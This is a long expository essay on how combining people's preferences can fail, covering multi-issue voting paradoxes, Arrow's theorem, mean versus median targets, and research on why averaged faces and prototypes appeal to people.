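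Hur and colleagues also compared different works by different artists, not the same scene with and without figures, so something else about the landscapes may explain part of the gap. They collected the ratings during the COVID-19 lockdowns, when people may have been unusually fond of empty countryside. Tastes also varied a lot. The average score was below 50 for 390 of the 420 paintings, but 399 of the 420 got a score of 75 or more from at least one person, so a low average doesn't mean that nobody likes a painting.

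When one choice depends on another, an obvious remedy is to ask about them in order, so that people choose the main course, hear the result and then choose the wine. Xia and colleagues show that this works well if everyone's choice of wine depends on the main course but never the reverse. Lacy and Niou found that voting in sequence prevents outcomes that everyone ranks last.

It doesn't prevent outcomes that are nearly as bad. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) studies voters who know each other's rankings and plan ahead. With ten yes-or-no issues there are 1,024 combinations, and a large enough group can end up with one that every voter ranks in their bottom seven. Everyone would prefer any of 969 others. The researchers constructed this worst case deliberately, and people answering questions about paintings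 don't plan ten questions ahead. For them the greater danger is probably having to answer an early question that depends on a later one.

### When people care most about different parts

Now suppose that the friends' preferences are separable, so each friend likes or dislikes a topping regardless of what else is on the pizza. Ana, for example, always dislikes anchovies. Each friend cares much more about avoiding the topping they dislike than about getting the two they like, so the disliked topping has a weight of 5 and each of the others has a weight of 1. A person's score for a pizza is the sum of the weights of the toppings on which they get their way.

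| | Mushrooms | Pineapple | Anchovies | Score for all three toppings | Score for plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes (1) | yes (1) | no (5) | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | yes (1) | no (5) | yes (1) | 2 | 5 |
| Cleo | no (5) | yes (1) | yes (1) | 2 | 5 |

All three voters would prefer a plain pizza to the winning one, so the winner is Pareto-dominated, even though they answered honestly and every topping won fairly. The example uses a weight of 5, but any weight above 2 is enough, because avoiding the disliked topping then matters more than getting both of the others.

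Benoît and Kornhauser (2009) describe the same situation in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*. Their example is a local election for sheriff, judge and fire chief, in which each of three voters cares mainly about a different post. All three voters would prefer the three losing candidates to the winners, even though each winner has two-thirds of the vote and each voter backed two of the three winners.

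Replacing majority rule with a more sophisticated rule doesn't help. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, considered every rule that decides yes-or-no questions one at a time, applies the same method to each and treats all voters alike. Of these rules, only majority voting can guarantee a Pareto-optimal result, and only when there are exactly two questions and an odd number of voters.

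The main step in their proof is to check whether the result is anybody's favorite combination. If it is, it can't be Pareto-dominated. If it isn't, everyone dislikes at least one part of it, and each person might care more about that part than about all the others together. In that case, everyone would prefer the combination with every answer reversed. So a maker who has only people's yes-or-no answers can't rule out that such a combination is Pareto-dominated.

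Benoît and Kornhauser extended the result to questions with more than two answers, such as a favorite color, and to rules that give some voters more influence than others. With at least three parts, or two parts if one of them has three or more options, the only part-by-part rule that never picks a Pareto-dominated whole is a dictatorship, in which one particular person gets their favorite on every part. For a picture, this means letting one person, such as the painter, decide everything. If the painter counts as one of the people and likes the result best, it can't be Pareto-dominated, even if everyone else hates it.

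These theorems show what can happen, but Özkal-Sanver and Sanver leave open how often it does. They also note that the problem disappears if everyone gives every part equal weight, because the majority's answers then have the fewest total mismatches. Large populations are almost never unanimous, so makers have more reason to worry about displeasing most people than about displeasing everyone.

That can happen even with equal weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls it Anscombe's paradox when a majority of voters are on the losing side of a majority of issues. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example that can be restated with pizza toppings. Two people want all three toppings, and three others each want only one, each a different one. Every topping passes by three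 votes to two. But the three who wanted only one topping each disagree with two of the three decisions, so a majority would prefer a plain pizza to one with all three toppings.

Anscombe's paradox can't happen if the winning answers are supported by an average of at least 75 percent of people. For the paradox to occur, more than half the people must each agree with less than half of the result. Even if everyone else agreed with all of it, average agreement would be below 75 percent. Baharav and colleagues proved that the rule also holds when people weight the issues differently, as long as the average takes their weights into account.

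The eleven winning answers behind *America's Most Wanted* had an average share of about 55 percent. These totals leave open whether most respondents disagreed with most of the answers.

### Demands that contradict each other

A pizza with three toppings is at least possible to make. Sometimes a majority asks for something that the same majority believes can't exist.

Three editors are writing instructions for a help page. They vote on whether the text should be under 100 words, whether it should cover every exception, and whether a text can do both. Dina votes yes on all three. Emil thinks a text can't do both, so he votes for the word limit and against covering every exception. Farah also thinks a text can't do both, but she votes for covering every exception and against the word limit. Both requirements pass by two votes to one, and the claim that a text can meet both fails by two votes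 to one. Each editor's position is consistent, but as a group they require a text that the majority thinks is impossible to write.

This is the *discursive dilemma*, which according to Baharav and colleagues can occur with as few as three judges and three topics. The specification itself is incoherent, so a writer has to break one of the instructions and can't tell from the votes which one. Dropping the exceptions gives only Emil what he asked for, and dropping the word limit gives only Farah what she asked for.

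A feature poll usually leaves out the third question, whether the features can be combined, so any disagreement about it stays hidden. In 1993, for example, nobody asked respondents whether one painting could have both photographic likeness and visible brushstrokes, so Melamid had to find out by trying to paint one. Trying is reasonable, because a vote can't make a text or a painting impossible. If Dina is right, a good enough writer can satisfy everyone's instructions, and the dilemma was only a mistake about what writers can do.

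### Arrow's theorem and cycles

It is tempting to blame all this on Arrow's theorem, the most famous result in voting theory. But the theorem concerns a different task. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked how to turn individual rankings of whole options into one group ranking. He assumed at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Voters may rank the options in any order, ties included, and the rule must always produce a complete and consistent group ranking, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Arrow proved that no rule can do this and also meet all of these conditions:

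- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the group ranks A against B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
- *No dictator*: there is no single voter whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference, whatever the others think.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that every way of combining preferences gives people something they don't want. Unanimity is one of the conditions, and a rule can keep it by giving up another. For example, the *Borda count* ranks options by how many pairwise comparisons they win over all voters and rivals. It violates independence, because adding or removing a third option can change the order of the other two. But if everyone prefers a plain pizza to one with three toppings, then the plain pizza beats everything that the loaded one beats on each person's list,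 and beats the loaded one too, so it gets the higher score. (Reward models also turn many people's comparisons into one ranking, so they have a voting rule hidden inside them.)

A rule that ranks whole artifacts and respects unanimity can't pick a Pareto-dominated one from those it ranks. Ana, Ben and Cleo got a bad pizza because nobody asked them to compare it with a plain one.

Ranking whole artifacts leaves other problems. Suppose one person prefers a lake scene, then a city scene, then a portrait. Another prefers the city, then the portrait, then the lake, and a third prefers the portrait, then the lake, then the city. Majorities of two to one prefer the lake to the city, the city to the portrait, and the portrait to the lake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces such *cycles* to Condorcet, who described them in the eighteenth century. Whichever picture wins, a majority would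 rather have one of the others. Still, each picture is somebody's favorite, so none is Pareto-dominated.

Brams and colleagues show that a cycle is a case of their paradox. If "lake or city?", "city or portrait?" and "portrait or lake?" are three questions on a ballot, the majority's answers form a circular ranking that no voter holds. They illustrate this with an 1846 vote in the House of Representatives on whether to pay for a settlement with Mexico and whether to ban slavery in any land the United States acquired. According to a later reconstruction of the members' preferences, majorities preferred the money with the ban to the money without it (by 93 to 79), the money without the ban to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the money with the ban. The ban passed that day, but a different order of voting could have produced a different winner.

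Minorities can still lose badly. If 51 percent of people slightly prefer a picture that the other 49 percent can't stand, the picture wins a majority vote without violating unanimity. Arrow's framework can't describe this problem because a ranking doesn't record how strongly anyone feels.

### What to check before combining the parts

A maker should keep the individual questionnaires, because most of these failures are easy to see there but don't show up in a table of percentages. The questionnaires show how many people chose the winning combination, how many disagree with more than half of it, and which combinations were more popular. In Los Angeles County, individual responses showed that about half the voters wanted either all of the environmental bonds or none.

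Yes-or-no answers don't show how much each feature matters to a person, so the maker has to ask. The most useful extra question is probably whether any feature would put the person off the whole thing. If the friends had asked each other that about toppings, they would have ordered the plain pizza.

The maker should also find out which answers depend on each other and let people choose those features together. With two main courses and two wines, people can easily rank all four pairings. Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters rank whole combinations or approve as many as they like, but they think ranking more than about eight is a burden. Three yes-or-no features already make eight combinations, so the maker should group only the features that interact and ask about the rest separately.

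Finally, someone should make a rough version before promising anyone the finished one. An editor can find out in an afternoon whether every exception fits into 100 words.

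## Averaging people's ideals into one target

Counting votes works for questions with a few fixed answers. When the answer is a number, such as a length or a temperature, makers usually average the replies.

Suppose 100 people will share one urn of tea. Fifty want it at 5°C and fifty want it at 65°C. The mean is 35°C, slightly cooler than bathwater. Whether that is a fair compromise or a temperature nobody wants depends on how quickly people's enjoyment falls as the tea gets further from their ideal.

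### How fast liking falls

First, suppose that displeasure grows with the square of the distance from a person's ideal. At 35°C everyone is 30 degrees from their ideal and loses 30², or 900. At either 5°C or 65°C, half the people lose nothing, but the other half are 60 degrees away and lose 3,600, for an average of 1,800.

No temperature gives a lower average loss than 35°C. If the tea is at *t* degrees, the average loss is 900 + (*t* − 35)². The 900 is the variance of the answers, which the choice of temperature can't change, and the rest is the loss added by missing the mean. The same reasoning works for any set of answers, so with squared losses the mean is always the best single target.

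Now suppose that people enjoy only what is close to their ideal. Let their liking be exp(−*d*²/200), where *d* is the distance from their ideal in degrees. Liking then follows a bell curve. It is 1 at the ideal, 0.61 ten degrees away and 0.14 twenty degrees away. At 35°C everyone's liking is about 0.01. At 5°C half the people have a liking of 1 and the rest have a liking of almost 0, so the average is 0.5.

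| Temperature of the tea | Average squared distance | Average distance | Average liking (bell curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 1,800 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 20°C | 1,125 | 30 | 0.16 |
| 35°C | 900 | 30 | 0.01 |
| 65°C | 1,800 | 30 | 0.50 |

The best temperature in the first case is the worst one between 5 and 65 in the second. But each person's ideal is the same in both cases, and so is their ranking, since they always prefer tea that is closer to their ideal. So a maker who collects only ideals or rankings can't tell which case applies.

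It would help to ask people whether they would rather have lukewarm tea for certain or toss a coin between iced and hot. With squared losses, everyone should take the lukewarm tea because the coin toss doubles their expected loss, but with the bell curve, everyone should toss the coin.

Even in the second case, no other temperature Pareto-dominates 35°C, because any change that pleases the iced-tea drinkers annoys the others. But if people would rather have no tea than tea they value at 0.01, 35°C is unacceptable to all 100.

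The mean also works well with the bell curve when people nearly agree. If half want 55°C and half want 65°C, tea at 60°C gives everyone 0.88, while tea at either ideal gives an average of 0.80. For two equal groups with this curve, the mean stops being the best target once their ideals are more than 20 degrees apart.

*The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared the same two curves using votes in the US Congress and found that legislators' curves were very nearly bell-shaped. In the paper's example, a legislator who wants no new fighter jets must choose between 1,000 and 998. With squared losses, that choice would matter more to the legislator than one between 60 and 58. Similarly, with squared losses, someone who wants tea at 5°C would mind a change from 60 to 65 degrees 23 times as much as a change from 5 to 10. That seems wrong,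 since tea at 60 degrees is already far too hot for them. But votes in Congress are only indirect evidence about tea, and the estimate depends on assumptions about the random part of each vote.

Tasting results are less clear-cut. For *Influences of Product Temperature on Emotional Responses* (2018), Pramudya and Seo served green tea to 78 regular drinkers. On a nine-point scale, average liking was 4.6 at 5°C, 5.3 at 25°C (room temperature) and 6.3 at 65°C. The room-temperature tea scored between the other two, not below both, so these drinkers were not split like the 100 in the example. Still, 24 percent ticked "disgusted" for it, compared with 3 percent for the hot tea.

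The middle option is sometimes a fair compromise. In *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards*, 100 people tasted five strengths of sugar water. The researchers classed 28 people as sweet-likers and 72 as sweet-dislikers by how they rated the strongest. It averaged 51 among the sweet-likers and −16 among the sweet-dislikers. The middle strength averaged 12 and 15, and its average across all 100 people was the highest of the five. Neither group liked it much on average, but a maker who could sell only one of these drinks should probably choose it.

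### Mean, median and mode

The mean is the best target if a person's displeasure grows with the square of the distance between the target and their ideal. If displeasure grows in proportion to distance, the best target is the *median*, the middle answer when the answers are in order. The *mode*, the most common answer, is best if people care only about getting exactly what they asked for, because it satisfies the largest number of them. If satisfaction instead follows a bell curve around each person's ideal, near misses also count, and the best target tends to be where the answers are most crowded.

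For the tea, 5°C and 65°C are equally common, so both are modes. The median isn't unique either, because every temperature from 5°C to 65°C has the same average distance from people's ideals. Statisticians usually take the midpoint of the two middle answers, which is again 35°C, so switching from the mean to the median wouldn't help. If one more hot-tea drinker arrives, the median jumps to 65°C, while the mean rises only to 35.3°C.

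The median and mode do better than the mean when one group is clearly larger. Wolchover's *Why Does Room-Temperature Coffee Taste So Bad?* reports an informal survey of 42 people in which 79 percent liked coffee best hot, 19 percent liked it iced, and one person preferred it lukewarm. If we take hot as 65°C, iced as 5°C and lukewarm as 25°C, the mean is about 53°C, but the median and mode are both 65°C.

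The median is also harder to manipulate than the mean. Among the five people sharing an office thermostat, the one who wanted 26 degrees could raise the mean from 21 to 26 by asking for 51, but the median would stay at 19.

### The median in a vote

The economist Duncan Black proved another advantage of the median in 1948. Suppose options lie on a single scale and everyone has *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that each person has one ideal point and prefers the nearer of any two options on the same side of it. If the number of voters is odd, the median ideal beats every other option in a majority vote.

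The proof is that if someone proposes hotter tea than the median voter wants, the median voter and everyone who wants colder tea than that will vote against the change, and together they are a majority. The same argument rules out colder tea. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, adds that with an even number of voters, no alternative beats any option between the two middle ideals. In the tea example, that range is 5°C to 65°C.

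An option can win every head-to-head vote even if almost nobody likes it. Suppose 49 people want tea at 5°C, 49 want it at 65°C and one wants it at 35°C. The person who wants 35°C is the median voter, so lukewarm tea beats iced tea by 50 votes to 49 and hot tea by the same margin. With the bell curve, the other 98 people get only 0.01 each from lukewarm tea. The votes show that most people prefer lukewarm tea to the opposite extreme, but not that they want to drink it.

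Preferences about drinks may not be single-peaked. *Effect of Temperature and Expectations On Liking for Beverages* (1988) confirmed that people like certain drinks at certain familiar temperatures and dislike them at others. Someone who enjoys both hot tea and iced tea, but not lukewarm tea, has two peaks. A survey that records only one ideal temperature for that person misses the other peak, which might be a temperature that suits everyone.

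Black's result usually fails when there is a second scale. Suppose three people are choosing how much sugar and milk to put in a shared tea, each from 0 to 10, and each person prefers whichever tea is closer to their ideal in straight-line distance. Ana wants neither (0, 0), Ben wants plenty of sugar and no milk (10, 0), and Cleo wants plenty of milk and no sugar (0, 10). The median is 0 on both scales, so they get Ana's tea. But Ben and Cleo both prefer (3, 3) to (0, 0). Ana and Ben prefer (3, 0) to (3, 3), and Ana and Cleo prefer (0, 0) to (3, 0), so majority votes lead back to Ana's tea.

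On a single scale, a majority opposes moving in either direction from the median voter's position. With two scales, there are infinitely many directions to move in. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) shows that, for a large population, a point is safe from defeat only if the people who want to move in any given range of directions exactly balance those who want to move the opposite way. *Radial Symmetry Does Not Preclude Condorcet Cycles* (Potthoff, 2022) notes that a closely related kind of symmetry rarely if ever occurs exactly, and that even when it does, majority preferences can still cycle if people give the scales different weights.

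Without that balance, majority preferences can cycle through almost all the options. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that someone who controls the order of votes can generally use a series of majority votes to move from almost any option to almost any other, including a Pareto-dominated one. Miller thinks that people exaggerate how chaotic this makes voting.

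*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) supports the mean under some conditions. Roughly, if people's ideals form a single cluster that thins out from the middle, no rival can win 64 percent of the vote against the mean voter's favorite, even when the options vary on several scales. Tea drinkers who split 70 to 30 between hot and iced don't meet this condition. Their mean ideal is 47°C, and 70 percent of them would vote for hotter tea.

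### The average airman

Even when people form a single cluster, very few may be near its center on every scale. The best-known demonstration is Gilbert Daniels's *The "Average Man"?* (1952), which used ten measurements useful for designing clothes, taken from a US Air Force survey of 4,063 flying personnel. Daniels counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. That range included roughly the middle 25 to 30 percent of men on most measurements and was at least as wide as a clothing size.

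Daniels then eliminated men one measurement at a time. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of those had an average sleeve length. The next six measurements left 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2 men. Neither of the last two was average on the tenth measurement, so nobody was average on all ten.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If the ten measurements were unrelated, about one man in 350,000 would be average on all of them. They are related, since tall men tend to have long arms, which is why two men were still average after nine measurements when we would otherwise expect none. But the relationships are too weak to produce many men who are average on all ten.

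The count isn't always zero. Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise with a slightly wider range and found three average people among 6,068 in a military database and none among 2,391 civilians. All three were men. The researchers had combined the sexes, and women fell outside the average range sooner, presumably because the sample was two-thirds male and its means were closer to men's measurements. They calculate that the military rate would mean 387 million average people worldwide, but 0.049 percent of 7.9 billion is about 4 million.

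Daniels's result is much better evidence that one uniform isn't enough than that the average is a bad target. On each measurement, more men are near the middle than near any other value, so a uniform cut to any other set of ten measurements would probably fit even fewer of them. If the Air Force could make only one uniform, the average might still be the least bad choice.

Daniels also gives an example where the average is a bad target for a single measurement. If builders made doorways as high as the average man, about half of men would have to stoop. A doorway of six feet one inch lets 95 percent of men through upright. A doorway that is too low bothers people much more than one that is too high, so the best height is well above the mean.

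A tailor can measure whether a sleeve is too long, whatever its wearer thinks of it. But someone may still love a picture that is quite different from their favorite, and people's tastes can change once they have seen it. Daniels's finding that nobody was average therefore doesn't show that nobody would like something average, and in some experiments people do like averages. The Greek sculptors in Melamid's story averaged bodies to make statues, which only have to look good, so an average body could work well for a statue even if it would make a poor pattern for a uniform.

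### Signs that a target lies between groups

The clearest warning that a target may suit few people is a chart of the answers with two peaks and a dip at the target. A maker has to look at the individual answers to see this, because a mean of 35°C could also come from 100 people who all want 35°C. The way a question is asked can also create the peaks. This may have happened in the 1993 poll, where interviewers seem to have asked whether people wanted a larger or a smaller painting before offering specific sizes.

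Average ratings can hide the same split. Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, had 30 people rate 144 computer-generated patterns. Average liking was highest for patterns of middling complexity, as many earlier studies had found. But when the researchers grouped people by their ratings, 20 tended to prefer simpler patterns and ten tended to prefer complex ones. They warn against designing for a "non-existent average observer".

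The grouping method could only split listeners into two to eight groups, so it was bound to produce at least two. But the two groups had strongly opposite tastes, and *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music* reports the same division among more than 300 listeners. A third group could still prefer the middle. In *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle*, some tasters liked sugar water more as it got sweeter, some liked it less, and others liked a medium sweetness best.

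High variance is another warning sign, but only when it is large compared with how much people will tolerate. The tea answers have a standard deviation of 30 degrees, which is a problem if people's liking drops sharply within 20 degrees of their ideal, but harmless if they will drink tea at any temperature. So the maker should measure tolerance too. The UC Davis Coffee Center's *Science Finds the Most Acceptable Coffee Drinking Temperature* describes a study that did this by having 118 people each taste 27 coffees and rate the temperature from "much too hot" to "much too cold". An easier way is to ask people for the hottest and coldest they would accept.

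Finally, the maker should compare the number of people close to the mean with the number close to other possible targets. Nobody in the tea example is within ten degrees of 35°C, but 50 people are within ten degrees of 5°C, so the mean is a poor choice. None of Daniels's airmen was close to the mean on all ten measurements, but no other single set would have suited many of them either, so they needed uniforms in several sizes.

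## Relying on the appeal of the typical

Unlike a uniform, which has to fit, a picture only has to please people, and there is good evidence that averages do. Some of the earliest evidence came from Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist who was looking for the typical criminal face.

In his 1878 talk *Composite Portraits*, Galton explained how he merged prison photographs. He pricked two holes in each one so that a stack of them would hang on the same pair of pins with the eyes lined up. If copying one portrait took 80 seconds, he exposed the same plate to each of eight portraits for ten seconds. Features that most of the faces shared came out sharp and dark, and individual peculiarities hardly showed.

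Galton tried this first on people convicted of murder, manslaughter and violent robbery. He thought the composites were much better looking than the criminals, whose "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared. He concluded that all composites are better looking than the faces in them, because averaging removes each face's particular irregularities. A. L. Austin, a New Zealander, had already written to Darwin that merging two women's portraits in a stereoscope improved their beauty "in every instance". Neither man mentions asking anyone else to rate the faces.

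Galton averaged faces, whereas the maker in the tea example averaged people's tastes. A composite of 100 faces contains no information about anyone's taste, so it is surprising that people like it. Makers also create composites, as when a songwriter studies last year's songs and writes something in the middle of them.

### Composite faces

Langlois and Roggman (1990), in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, ran the test that Galton hadn't. They digitized photographs of three sets of men's faces and three sets of women's, averaged the faces within each set mathematically, and asked adults to rate the composites and the individual faces. The adults found the composites more attractive than almost all the faces that went into them, and rated composites higher when they included more faces.

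The effect can be small when a composite includes only a few faces. Carr, Huber and colleagues pointed out in *The Ugliness-in-Averageness Effect* (2017) that Langlois and Roggman had found a clear advantage only for composites of eight or more faces. Carr and colleagues had 151 students rate 56 individual faces and 28 two-face blends on a scale from 1 to 9. The blends averaged 4.32 and the individual faces 4.20. The difference was statistically reliable, but someone choosing between two particular faces would hardly notice it.

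Langlois, Roggman and Musselman (1994), in *What Is Average and What Is Not Average About Attractive Faces?*, reviewed several rival explanations for the appeal of blended faces, including that blending softens a face as a blurry photograph does, and argued that none of them accounts for the results. Rhodes and Tremewan (1996), in *Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness*, provided better evidence by using a caricature program, which can move a face closer to the average or further from it without layering photographs. Faces became more attractive as they moved closer to the average.

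The finding has held up well. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Two Faces of Attractiveness*, the psychologist Jamin Halberstadt, who has also done much of the research on when the finding does not hold, said that no study had failed to show it.

### Dogs, watches and piano playing

One explanation is that people evolved to find average faces attractive because an unusual face may be a sign of poor health. Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006), in *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind*, give two reasons to doubt that this fully explains the preference: the link between an average face and actual health is fairly weak, and people also like average examples of things that are not potential mates. Halberstadt and Gillian Rhodes reported this for dogs, birds and watches in 2000. In 2003 they reported it for birds, fish and cars, using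 pictures that a computer had made more average.

The psychologist Bruno Repp found something similar in music. In 1997 he averaged the timing of piano performances, including some of Schumann, and produced artificial performances with that timing. Experienced listeners ranked these above the real performances for quality, whether the real pianists were students or professionals, but below them for individuality.

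A maker should worry about that second ranking. Someone judging a piano exam might give the averaged pianist top marks, but someone who already owns three recordings of the piece has little reason to buy a fourth that sounds like all of them. Repp's listeners compared performances, and a high rank for quality doesn't show which one they would pay to hear.

### Why typical things are easy to like

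Psychologists call the most typical member of a category its *prototype*, which is often close to the average member, as a robin-sized brown bird is for birds. People recognize prototypes faster than unusual members, and this ease of taking something in is called *processing fluency*. The proposed explanation for the appeal of typical things is that ease feels mildly good and people attribute the feeling to what they are looking at. Ease might feel good because it means recognition has succeeded, or because familiar things have usually turned out to be harmless.

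Winkielman and colleagues tested this with patterns of dots, which have nothing to do with health or mating. They placed eight dots at random on a grid to make a prototype, then moved the dots to make variants. At the lowest of four levels of distortion, each dot had a 75 percent chance of staying where it was. At the highest, every dot moved, by about two and a half times its own width on average. They made two families of patterns this way, called "Acks" and "Blubs".

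Sixty-eight students first looked at 80 variants, but never at the prototypes. They then rated the attractiveness of 120 new variants, and finally sorted them into Acks and Blubs as fast as they could. Sorting time measured fluency. Another 66 students did nearly the same thing with distorted squares and diamonds. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

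| | Random dots | Squares and diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and sorting time | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Distortion and attractiveness | −0.37 | −0.80 |
| Sorting time and attractiveness | −0.48 | −0.78 |
| Distortion and attractiveness, holding sorting time constant | −0.20 | −0.62 |

More distorted patterns took longer to sort and were less attractive. Fluency seems to be part of the explanation, because the numbers in the last row are smaller but not zero. If it were the whole explanation, they would be zero, because two patterns that take equally long to sort would be equally attractive however distorted they were. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that a distorted square may also look bad simply because it is a poor example of a square.

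These correlations have two weaknesses. The researchers measured sorting time but didn't control it, so some other quality could make a pattern both quick to sort and nice to look at. They also averaged the students' ratings of each pattern before calculating the correlations, so the results describe the group's average taste, and some students may have preferred the messier patterns.

A third experiment partly addressed the first weakness. Twenty-one students watched 15 variants of one dot pattern, each for a second, while electrodes recorded their smiling and frowning muscles. Then they saw the prototype of those variants, which was new to them, and the prototype of a family they had never seen. Both prototypes were random arrangements of dots, and only the students' viewing history made one of them typical. The students' smiling muscles responded more to the typical one within the first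 second, and the students said they liked it more. A variant they had seen before got no reliable boost.

So about 20 seconds of looking is enough to create a slight taste for the middle of a category. This helps Danto's side of the argument about blue landscapes, since people who have looked at calendars all their lives have had far more practice. It doesn't rule out an inherited taste. (Raters may favor typical text from a chatbot for the same reason.)

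### The average is rarely the favorite

Langlois and Roggman's composites beat almost all the individual faces, but a few were rated at least as attractive. In 1994 David Perrett and colleagues looked at what makes the best faces better than the average. As Humboldt FaceLab's *The ‘Averageness Hypothesis’ of attractiveness* describes, they photographed 60 young women, had people rate the faces from 1 to 7, and made one composite of all 60 and another of the 15 with the highest ratings. People preferred the composite of 15, and they liked it even more when the researchers exaggerated its differences from the composite of all 60.

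This is compatible with Rhodes and Tremewan's finding that caricatures were not attractive. An ordinary caricature exaggerates whatever is unusual about a face, such as a long chin or close-set eyes, while Perrett's team exaggerated only what attractive faces have in common. Both results make sense if most departures from the average make a face worse and a few make it better. The average is then a safe choice, but the ideal is some distance away from it.

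Averaging alone can't find that better direction, because finding it requires asking people which examples they like. A maker who has ratings can average only the highest-rated quarter of the examples, as Perrett did. That should work better for faces than for pictures, because people agree more about which faces they like.

People also like things to be new. In a 2003 study of consumer products, Paul Hekkert and colleagues found that typicality and novelty both make a design more appealing. Typical products are seldom novel, so neither quality seemed to matter much until the researchers statistically held the other constant. People liked novelty as long as the product was still a good example of its kind. An average kettle therefore has the appeal of being typical but lacks the appeal of being new.

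### Blends of people we know

Galton noticed an exception to his rule. Art and Medicine reproduces his later remark that people "did not like being mixed up with their brothers and sisters" in a composite, a feeling he called curious and rather silly.

Halberstadt, Winkielman and others showed in 2013 that the feeling is common. They blended the faces of celebrities famous in either the Netherlands or New Zealand, but not both. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Beauty in the Average or the Individual?*, Dutch participants found blends of New Zealand celebrities more attractive than the originals, and blends of Dutch celebrities less attractive. New Zealanders showed the opposite pattern. Both groups saw the same pictures, so the difference must have come from what the viewers knew.

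Carr and colleagues thought this study left questions open. Fans might object to anyone tampering with a favorite star's face. The study also couldn't show whether people disliked the blends or only liked them less than the originals. To find out, Carr and colleagues taught 74 students the names of 28 people whose faces they didn't know, over seven rounds of study and testing. The students then rated those faces, 28 faces they hadn't studied, and blends made from each set.

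Blends of the studied faces scored 0.47 points lower than the studied faces but 0.27 points higher than blends of unstudied faces. Blending made no reliable difference among the unstudied faces. So studying the faces made both them and their blends more attractive, but the blends gained less. "Ugliness" in the paper's title refers only to this relative loss.

The researchers attribute this to how memory works. A face feels familiar to the extent that it matches everything we remember. After a brief look at many faces, we remember each one vaguely, and a blend matches several of these memories at once. Once we know the faces well, we also remember details that the blend gets wrong, so it matches less closely. Blends of one studied and one unstudied face also lost appeal, even though they didn't combine two people the students knew, which supports this explanation. The researchers also varied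 how often students saw each face, and with more viewings the students' preference shifted from the blends to the originals.

This could matter for anyone who averages well-loved works. Someone who has heard two songs once each might enjoy a song halfway between them, while a devoted fan of both would notice what is missing. These experiments did not test songs, though, and faces may be a special case.

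### Blends across categories

A blend can also be hard to categorize. Halberstadt and Winkielman (2013), in *Easy on the eyes, or hard to categorize*, found that people usually preferred blends of two white faces to the originals. The preference shrank or vanished only when people first had to sort each blend by which "parent" it came from and the sorting was difficult. In further studies, people who first classified mixed-race faces by race found them less attractive, and the usual tendency to smile at them reversed.

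Owen, Halberstadt and colleagues (2016), in *Johnny Depp, Reconsidered*, did the same with gender. They blended ten pairs of faces, each a man and a woman, in steps of 10 percent. Half of the 81 students decided whether each face was male or female before rating it, and the rest pressed the spacebar when they saw it. Students who had to decide took longest to classify the faces in the middle, and they rated those faces lower than the trend for the other faces would predict. The ratings from students who pressed the spacebar showed no such dip.

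In that first study, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. A second study with 112 students found the same pattern, which did not appear when people sorted faces by race instead of gender. The dip is again only relative, because students who sorted by gender gave higher ratings overall (5.24 versus 4.68). An androgynous face could therefore fall relative to the other faces without scoring lower than it did in the spacebar group.

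Other evidence shows how much a blend's appeal depends on how people categorize it. The University of Otago, where Halberstadt works, says that blends of two people of different races are usually more appealing than blends within one race. More recently, researchers showed Asian–Caucasian faces to Chinese and white American viewers, and the title of PsyPost's *Evolutionary psychology study finds biracial individuals are perceived more positively across cultures* suggests that both groups responded well. However, *Locating attractiveness in the face space* reports that average features make a face more attractive only when they are average for the group it belongs to. People seem to like a blend when they see it as a good example of something, such as a human face, and to like it less when they have to decide which of two things it is.

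Lukewarm tea fits this account because its temperature is typical for a liquid but makes it a bad example of both hot tea and iced tea. That may be why room-temperature tea disgusted some of Pramudya and Seo's tasters. *America's Most Wanted* has a similar problem if a viewer tries to classify it as a landscape, a history painting or a vacation snapshot. Nobody has tested whether that is what puts people off.

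### Typical members of disliked categories

Vogel, Ingendahl and Winkielman (2020) showed in *The Architecture of Prototype Preferences* that the most typical member of a category isn't always the best liked when people hate the category. Ease of recognition therefore doesn't always feel good. They taught students two families of dot patterns as before, but showed each pattern next to a photograph. One family always appeared with photographs of pleasant things, such as a puppy, and the other with photographs of unpleasant things, such as dental treatment. The students then rated the patterns from 1 to 9.

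| | Prototype | New variant | Variant already seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant photographs, experiment 1 | 6.30 | 6.00 | 6.07 |
| Pleasant photographs, experiment 2 | 6.22 | 5.81 | 5.96 |
| Unpleasant photographs, experiment 1 | 4.01 | 4.20 | 4.13 |
| Unpleasant photographs, experiment 2 | 3.35 | 3.68 | 3.60 |

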